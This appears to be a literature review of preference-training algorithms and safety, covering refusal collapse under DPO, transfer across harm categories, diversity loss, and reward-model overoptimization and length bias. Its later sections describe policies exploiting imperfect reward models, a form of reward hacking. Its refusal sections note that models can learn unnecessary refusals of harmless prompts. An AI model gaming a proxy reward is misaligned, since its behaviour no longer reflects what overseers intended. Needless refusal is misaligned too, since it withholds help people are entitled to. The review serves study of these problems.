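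The choice of training samples can have a large effect under PPO. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) kept PPO and changed which samples contributed to each update of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. When the selection targeted expected reward, the most effective methods cut toxicity to about a tenth of the level after standard PPO. When it targeted training loss, toxicity stayed close to that level. These results held across four toxicity classifiers, only one of which had supplied the training reward, so exploiting errors in the reward model is an unlikely explanation.

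Other studies are less useful for ranking the algorithms. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method beats standard offline baselines on RealToxicityPrompts, but such claims need independent tests. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO for safety in Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore, and found KTO's training unstable. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports safety gains from GRPO but, for lack of resources, does not fully compare it with PPO or DPO.

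The findings about how DPO lowers toxicity may not apply to other algorithms. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on versions of UltraFeedback with six algorithms. For Qwen3 4B, the models trained with every algorithm except ORPO scored within 0.11 points of each other on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality. But KTO and GRPO made chosen and rejected responses easier to distinguish by the model's internal activity, while DPO made them harder to distinguish. Sinha and colleagues studied preferences in general, not toxicity.

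### How training to refuse can produce compliance

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO, is especially dangerous when both responses are refusals. Suppose a model receives a harmful request. It gives a plain refusal 50% of the time, a firmer refusal 40% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time. A reward model slightly prefers the plain refusal, so DPO trains on the plain refusal as chosen and the firm one as rejected. Training could lead to either of these outcomes:

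| Response | Before DPO | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal (chosen) | 50% | 81% | 20% |
| Firm refusal (rejected) | 40% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 10% | 78% |

In both outcomes, the chosen response is about nine times as probable as the rejected one, up from 1.25 times. The difference between their log-ratios is 2, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 in both cases. But in outcome B, the model refuses only 22% of the time instead of 90%.

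How language models represent text explains why training might lead to outcome B. A model computes the dot product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next token, and tokens with larger dot products are more likely. A DPO update moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose each response is a single token, and its vector has one coordinate for refusing and one for wording. The plain refusal is (2, 1), the firm refusal (3, 0) and the harmful answer (−2, 0). The chosen vector (the plain refusal) minus the rejected one (the firm refusal) is (−1, 1). Moving the text vector by that amount changes the plain refusal's score by −1, the firm refusal's by −3 and the harmful answer's by +2. Converting the new scores to probabilities gives outcome B. The rejected response refuses more strongly than the chosen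 one, so moving away from it also moves the text vector away from refusing. This example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training changes them too.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed such shifts in real models. They trained OLMo 1B to answer "No" instead of "Never" to a single prompt. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average. But after 25 updates, most of the probability had moved to the harmless lower-case "no". The dangerous shift was temporary in this case, so the experiment doesn't show that training leaves lasting damage.

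Their experiment with full responses is more worrying. They took Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained as assistants, and had each write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They used a judge model to identify refusals and always labeled a refusal as preferred over a compliant response. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

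DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so refusals might have fallen less with a lower learning rate. Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent the drop.

### Repairing the pairs or the loss

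Razin and colleagues' main repair was to remove pairs whose two responses looked too similar to the model. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens in each response, giving $H_c$ for the chosen response and $H_r$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the dot product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of $H_c$. A higher score means the responses are more similar. In tests on UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores consistently caused more likelihood displacement, while similarity in wording did not predict the displacement.

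For the refusal data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to score lower than pairs with two responses of the same kind. DPO on the filtered pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term to the loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen response also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

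The two repairs work differently. For Llama, ordinary DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses by 48.1. With the imitation term, it rose by 28.6. With filtering, it still fell by 27.7, so filtering reduced likelihood displacement but did not stop it. A fall in the probability of one refusal does little harm if the probability shifts to other refusals.

Filtering may help partly because it reduces the amount of training. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is only 18, less than one batch of 32. Training on so few pairs could avoid the fall in refusals just by changing the model less, although it wouldn't explain why refusals rose. A comparison with a random 5% of the pairs would help separate these effects. Better evidence comes from training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant responses. In both cases, refusal rates fell as they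 had with the full dataset.

The algorithm causes the damage, because DPO's loss doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, but changing the data can prevent it. Xu and colleagues also made DPO safer by filtering SafeRLHF pairs. Changes to the training method can also have large effects. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, giving the first tokens extra weight greatly improved Mistral 7B. The starting model mattered almost as much there, because ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave Llama 3 8B a safety rate 33 points higher than Mistral's.

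PPO might avoid the problem without filtering, since it trains on its own samples, but Razin and colleagues tested only DPO and IPO.

### Safety pairs from one model or several

A very clear difference between the two responses in a preference pair can also cause problems. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, which included 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying the source of the responses.

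GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses to 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, on a five-point scale. The attack success rate is the share of responses with the most harmful score:

| Model | GPT-4o's response over the model's own | Best over worst from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best over worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
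| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 22% | 26% | 14% |

Pairs from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. Taking the chosen responses from GPT-4o gave much worse results, as did taking them from larger open models (55% on average) or using the dataset's human-chosen responses (57%). But on five general benchmarks, the source of the pairs changed a model's average by no more than 2 points. Those runs used UltraFeedback prompts, and most of the benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, which preference training rarely changes much.

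The table overstates the effect of using one model instead of several, because the labelling changed too. A reward model picked both responses in the 11-model pairs and in the pairs from the model's own responses, and the average rate fell from 22% to 14% between these two columns. In the GPT-4o pairs, the model's own response was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. DPO may therefore have taught the models to avoid their own refusals.

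Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned to recognize superficial cues of style instead of what makes a response safe. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates. Pairs from the model's own responses were harder to separate, and their loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, moderately separable pairs gave the safest models.

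The researchers tried to identify the cue by removing possible cues one at a time, but they couldn't. The model trained on pairs of human-chosen responses and its own responses had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt. Style may still be responsible, but mislabelled refusals explain these results at least as well.

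The ranking also depends on how one counts a successful attack. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, based on standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the 11-model pairs did better than the model's own pairs on five of the six models and tied on the other. For Llama 2, the attack success rate was 42% with the 11-model pairs and 66% with the model's own. Keyword counts miss refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's scores are probably more accurate, but the reversal makes the 8-point advantage less certain.

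### Refusing harmless requests

Neither Razin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether their models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly in both studies. The omission matters especially for the filtering repair, because Xu and colleagues' most heavily filtered pairs made DPO safe but unhelpful. The two toxicity studies measured the quality of ordinary text but didn't test refusals.

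*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports results for both kinds of prompt. These are the refusal rates before and after DPO for three models that had already had SFT:

| Model | Harmless prompts, SFT | Harmless prompts, DPO | Harmful prompts, SFT | Harmful prompts, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |

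Reordering the training data changed these rates by less than one point, but the effect of DPO differed between models. On harmful prompts alone, DPO seems to have made Llama safer and ALLaM and Qwen less safe. However, all three became worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between their refusal rates for the two narrowed by 5.9 points for Llama, 4.0 for ALLaM and 2.0 for Qwen. Llama's apparent gain in safety came with a much larger rise in unnecessary refusals.

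## Safety training tested on a different category of harm

Most of the safety tests so far used harmful prompts much like those in the training pairs. A released model also receives kinds of harmful requests that its preference data never covered. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on one category of harm and tested them on another, varying both the algorithm and the data. They conclude that the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

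### From cybercrime to violence

The team started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, before any assistant training. The source category was cybercrime, with about 12,300 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The target category was violence and physical harm, with about 6,800 prompts. They compared SFT alone with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO.

In most runs, the preference pairs covered only cybercrime, and the earlier SFT stage used responses from the source category, the target category or both. DPO, KTO and ORPO also ran without SFT.

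One setting used new data in both stages. A larger teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote three responses to each violent prompt, with instructions to decline anything dangerous and offer useful alternatives. These became the chosen responses, and the dataset's original response became the rejected one. Karouzos and colleagues call this pseudo-labelling, although the teacher wrote responses and did not judge any.

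The safety score is the share of a model's responses that OpenAI's moderation service does not flag as unsafe.

### Better responses helped in both categories

With a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs, GRPO brought Llama to 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. With the teacher's data, it reached 99.8% and 95.6%, about 56 points higher in each category.

The problem seems to be the cybercrime data more than poor transfer, because training on that data left the model unsafe even on cybercrime. The teacher's responses covered only violence, yet training on them made the model almost perfectly safe on cybercrime too. Safety therefore transferred very well from violence to cybercrime, although the study set out to test transfer in the opposite direction.

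Other papers also suggest that safety training can carry over from one kind of harm to another. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that different types of harmful output share one mechanism inside the model. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), DPO made a 1-billion-parameter Llama safer towards a demographic group left out of its training data. The training transferred less well to an unfamiliar jailbreak strategy, where the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 6% to 39%.

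The quality of the responses seems to have mattered more than their category. OLMo scored about 41% on violence when trained to imitate the dataset's own responses to violent prompts, below the untrained model's 48.2%, but 95.6% when trained to imitate the teacher's responses to the same prompts. Even the chosen response in a pair can be unsafe, and the SFT runs on the target category used the dataset's responses without labels. *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise found that safety gains from SFT depend heavily on the dataset, and that only one of the datasets it tested helped consistently across harm categories.

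### Separating the teacher from the topic

The pseudo-labelling runs changed two things at once, because they brought in both target-category prompts and a stronger model's responses. A parallel test on summaries helps to separate them. Its source domain was Reddit posts and its target domain was news articles, and GPT-5 nano compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates on news after SFT alone:

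| SFT data | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Human summaries of news articles | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 83.4% | 70.5% |

Moving to the right domain added 19 points for Llama and nothing for OLMo. Replacing the human summaries with the teacher's then added 28 points for Llama and 32 for OLMo. The judge preferred the teacher's summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of a sample, so a model could reliably score well by learning to write like the teacher.

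Training on a tenth of the teacher's data instead of all of it changed Llama's win rates on news by less than 1.5 points, whether the algorithm was SFT, DPO, KTO or ORPO. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data's relevance to the domain matters more than its volume. The experiment shows that volume mattered little, but the teacher's quality would explain the result as well as the data's relevance would.

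"Data strategy" in this study therefore largely means access to a much stronger model. A developer who can only collect more pairs of the original quality shouldn't expect gains of 50 points.

### How much the algorithm still mattered

The effect of the algorithm on safety depended on the data. The table gives OLMo's scores on violence when the SFT and preference stages used the same data:

| Algorithm | Cybercrime pairs | Teacher's responses on violence | Gain from the teacher |
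|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.1% | 63.1% | 5.0 |
| KTO | 61.6% | 95.8% | 34.2 |
| ORPO | 41.9% | 96.3% | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 46.6% | 96.0% | 49.4 |

With the teacher's data, KTO, ORPO and GRPO scored within half a point of each other and barely improved on the 95.6% safety score that SFT had already achieved. DPO lowered that score by 32.5 points with the same data, so a developer who considered only the data would have missed the drop.

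The pairs may explain the fall under DPO. The teacher's responses and the dataset's original ones probably differ in style as well as safety, and Wang and colleagues found that DPO on pairs from two such different sources left models easy to attack. But KTO used the same responses without this damage. DPO's learning rate was also about twelve times KTO's, which may have moved the model further from its safe starting point. Without runs at other learning rates, it is hard to know how much of the fall came from DPO's loss function.

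DPO doesn't always erase earlier safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and most of the safety remained. The setting was quite different, because those agents used tools over several steps and their earlier safety training was also DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO for safety when no teacher is available, but its apparent advantage over DPO is mostly an effect of the starting point. On OLMo, KTO reached 76.5% on violence, compared with DPO's 58.1%, but only the DPO run had gone through SFT first. When both followed the same SFT on cybercrime, KTO led by only 3.4 points, and when SFT included responses about violence, DPO was slightly ahead. Skipping SFT mattered even more on Llama, where KTO scored 70.5% without it and 35.5% after SFT on cybercrime.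 Imitating the dataset's often unsafe responses during SFT may have done damage that KTO could not undo.

PPO did not benefit from the teacher's safety data. On OLMo, its models scored about 12 points higher on violence than on cybercrime in every data setting, nearly the same gap as the untrained model. Every other method trained on the teacher's data scored higher on cybercrime.

A fault in these PPO runs, such as loading the wrong starting weights, seems at least as likely as poor tuning to explain the lack of improvement. Poor tuning is possible because PPO used batches of 64, the size that had worked badly for Xu and colleagues on programming problems. But GRPO did well with the same batch size and learning rate. Poor tuning also doesn't easily explain why PPO ended near the untrained model's scores after an SFT stage that should have made the model safe. PPO improved with the teacher's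 data on summaries, so the problem was not general, and the safety result is poor evidence against the algorithm.

### Another study favours PPO and DPO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached a nearly opposite ranking. They trained LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, on a mixture of general instructions and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They then tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF and two other safety datasets. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests:

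| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The four preference algorithms were within 6 points of each other on prompts from the training dataset, but differed by up to 50 points on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on prompts from the training dataset would have concluded that the algorithm hardly mattered.

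This is the better evidence for an effect of the algorithm, since all four learned from the same data. It isn't a clean test of new categories of harm, though, because the datasets cover many overlapping categories and differ in how their prompts are written. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalized poorly because its loss includes an imitation term, but that can't explain KTO's results.

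PPO's success depended on more than a good reward model. When the same reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, compliance on DataAdvisor fell only to 88.1%. The SFT model probably wrote too few safe responses for selection to help much, whereas PPO could make them more common.

The choice of pairs may explain why DPO did so much better here than on OLMo. Janiak and colleagues used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the same filter that made DPO safer in the Tsinghua experiments. Karouzos and colleagues describe pairs labelled by which response is safer and mention no such filter. The starting models and tests also differ, so this is a guess.

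### What the moderation score leaves out

Karouzos and colleagues report near-perfect refusal rates from pseudo-labelling. But like Razin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, they did not test harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. The teacher had instructions to give more than a bare refusal, and its students may have learned to do the same, but the refusal rate doesn't measure whether they did.

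An unflagged response isn't necessarily a refusal either. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a safety classifier rated about 10% of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts as safe even though they contained no recognizable refusal. Some responses may be vague or off the point, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that safety judgements of incoherent text are unreliable. This matters most for the untrained models, which often don't answer questions properly.

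Measuring safety and helpfulness separately would make the results easier to interpret. OpenAI did this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), where reviewers rated the safety of each response and separately ranked how helpful it was. Janiak and colleagues also measured unnecessary refusals, which stayed below 2.5% for all four preference algorithms at the same sampling temperature. Blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the success of PPO and DPO, although they did not test harmless prompts designed to look harmful, as XSTest does.

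The planned test also covers only one direction of transfer, from cybercrime to violence. The opposite result with the teacher's data is encouraging, but two categories can't show how safety training would carry over to less similar harms.

### The cost in diversity

The teacher's data also made the models' writing more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model summarize the same news article 16 times and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference:

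| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on both domains, then Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SFT on news, then Reddit preferences | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The student models reproduced the teacher's writing patterns. About 10% of the summaries from a DPO model trained on the teacher's data followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and 0.2% of the human ones.

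Karouzos and colleagues write that online training preserves diversity, but their results clearly show this only with the teacher's data. With that data, GRPO kept more than three times as much diversity as the offline methods and had a similar win rate of 80.2%. PPO's diversity was nearly as high, but its win rate was only 61.4%, so it may have stayed diverse partly because it learned less. With Reddit data alone, PPO was the least diverse. When SFT used news articles, the algorithms hardly differed.

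The same researchers examined diversity in finished models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B that had gone through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with different data. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks:

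| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left after SFT. Someone testing only one version could have attributed the loss to the wrong stage. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model.

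Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity. These models also skipped the SFT and DPO data, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity better than DPO does. They also gained less from training in some areas, such as creative writing, where they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model, while Think and Instruct won more than 97%.

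## The quality of the reward model

PPO, GRPO and most forms of online DPO train the policy on human preferences only through a reward model, so the reward model's errors affect the policy whichever of these algorithms a developer picks. This is the usual argument for improving the reward model before worrying about the algorithm. It assumes that a better reward model produces a better policy, and that this gain is larger than the gain from switching algorithms.

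### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of prolonged optimization against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

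The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With PPO, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up values of $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at a KL divergence of 20, and the whole gain is gone at a divergence of 148. In the experiments, larger reward models had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 in this example raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it out to a divergence of 106. A better reward model therefore allows more optimization before quality falls.

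The KL penalty made training stop at a lower divergence, but it did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which the Allen Institute used in its best-of-16 test. PPO moved much further from the initial policy for the same gain. At equal proxy scores the two methods behaved more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. Even with the same reward model, the optimization method still made some difference.

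More preference data also raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but training on the same pairs four times brought no gain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on what a given amount of data can support. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the initial policy can't exceed

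$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p$ = 0.001 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3. The limit is then 3.3 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise it. Increasing the number of comparisons to a million raises the limit only to 3.9. The largest of many random draws from a normal distribution grows similarly slowly, averaging 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

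This limit holds for every algorithm that learns from the comparisons, which supports the view that the data limit how well any algorithm can do. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize between them.

In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as the formula predicts. For the smallest reward model, however, $\log M$ fitted the growth almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Greater variety of prompts may therefore explain part of the gain. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

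### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a target. They tried seven values of β for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

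Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in $d$ fitted them about as well. When the KL constraint was weak, most models did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The Allen Institute ran DPO for three passes with a weak constraint in its comparison of fourteen datasets, so some of its DPO models may have been trained past their peak.

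IPO overoptimized less than DPO, and almost not at all with the largest model. IPO also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, so DPO might get some of the same benefit from a higher β.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimization in DPO to responses that don't appear in the preference pairs, because DPO's loss doesn't determine their probability. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. It also means developers can't reduce overoptimization by improving the reward model, so they have to adjust the pairs, the strength of the KL constraint or the length of training.

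### Do better reward models give better policies?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine popular reward models by using each to label data for DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's favourite became the chosen response, and the rejected one came from a random place in its ranking. The team then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 blind votes:

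| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma) | 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best reward model clearly improved the policy, while the bottom four left its performance about the same. Larger reward models were not reliably better, since the largest came last and the 7B InternLM2 model beat the 20B one.

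The reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench, the benchmark the Allen Institute's study also used, tended to produce policies that people liked less. All nine already scored well on it, so the test covers only a narrow range of scores. Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, which includes human votes from the Arena, and report a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores. They compared dozens of combinations of measures and topics across only nine policies, so the best correlations probably overstate how well the benchmark would predict new results. Several team members had also worked on Athene, the winner, though voters didn't know which model had written a response.

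The 44-point gap between the best and worst reward models corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. Mahadik and colleagues found a much larger gap, roughly 295 points, between the best and worst plausible settings of DPO, although they used a different model and different tests. In these experiments, choosing among well-known reward models made less difference than tuning the algorithm can make.

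Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test with PPO in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, on new prompts that cover skills such as factuality, maths and safety. They used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before preference training. DPO on the preference data they used for reward models had raised that average to 60.3.

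Very weak reward models produced weaker policies. But among suitable reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the new benchmark, a better score made little difference, and PPO performed about as well as DPO with all of them. The Allen Institute's 13B and 70B reward models had shown a similar pattern. The best PPO policy beat DPO, but Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings, which favours PPO.

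A poor match between reward model and policy did far more harm. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, even though both descend from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark therefore hardly improved the policy.

This mismatch between the reward model and the policy may matter less for DPO. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the InternLM2 7B reward model came from a different family than the Llama policy and still gave one of the better results. A direct test would have to use the same reward models with both algorithms.

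Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results much better than they predicted PPO results. Across 113 reward models, the score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses the models picked from sets of 16. Best-of-n depends only on which response the reward model scores highest, whereas PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

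*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the distance between scores matters. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. When this variance is low, the policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same reward, and the gradient is close to zero. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

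For example, suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20% | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Middle | 40% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst | 40% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, since it scores the worst response above the middle one. But the reward variance is only 0.0002 under model A and 0.14 under model B.

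With a learning rate of 1, a basic policy gradient step changes each response's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Under model A, the average reward is 0.496, so the best response's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.024 = 0.005. Under model B, the average is 0.28, so the logit rises by 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144. After one step, the best response has a probability of 20.1% with A and 23.7% with B. The expected true reward rises from 0.400 to 0.402 with A and to 0.420 with B, so the increase is about twelve times as large with the less accurate model.

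Multiplying all of model A's rewards by 25 would solve the problem in this example. In practice, a reward model's scores may vary widely across responses in general but be almost equal for the responses that one particular policy generates. Rescaling to a common overall range doesn't fix that.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback prompts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, defined the true reward. Some of the other reward models learned from pairs that the policy had written, and others from UltraFeedback's original pairs. The researchers made one more by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order:

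| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts.

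High variance alone did not make a reward model effective. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the least accurate one had the highest variance every time. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but not the true reward. The most effective reward model also differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard cannot show which is best for every policy.

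The importance of reward variance depends on the algorithm. If a reward model only labels pairs for DPO, squeezing its scores closer together has no effect, because the order of the responses stays the same. The perfectly accurate model that led to slow learning under RLOO would therefore be an ideal labeller for DPO. GRPO's normalization within each group would also undo a uniform squeeze like model A's. However, Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions extend to GRPO, so this normalization may not fully solve the problem. A ranking of reward models found with one algorithm may not hold for another.

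### How a bias in the data reaches the policy

A bias toward longer responses is the best-known example of a flaw that passes from the data to the policy. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these judgements gives the longer response a reward 0.41 higher. If the reference model writes long and short responses equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy under the shared objective writes long ones 98% of the time. PPO and DPO have the same optimum, so switching between them wouldn't remove the bias.

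*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the reward gained in early open-source PPO training. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. This result casts doubt on comparisons from that period in which the judge also favored long answers.

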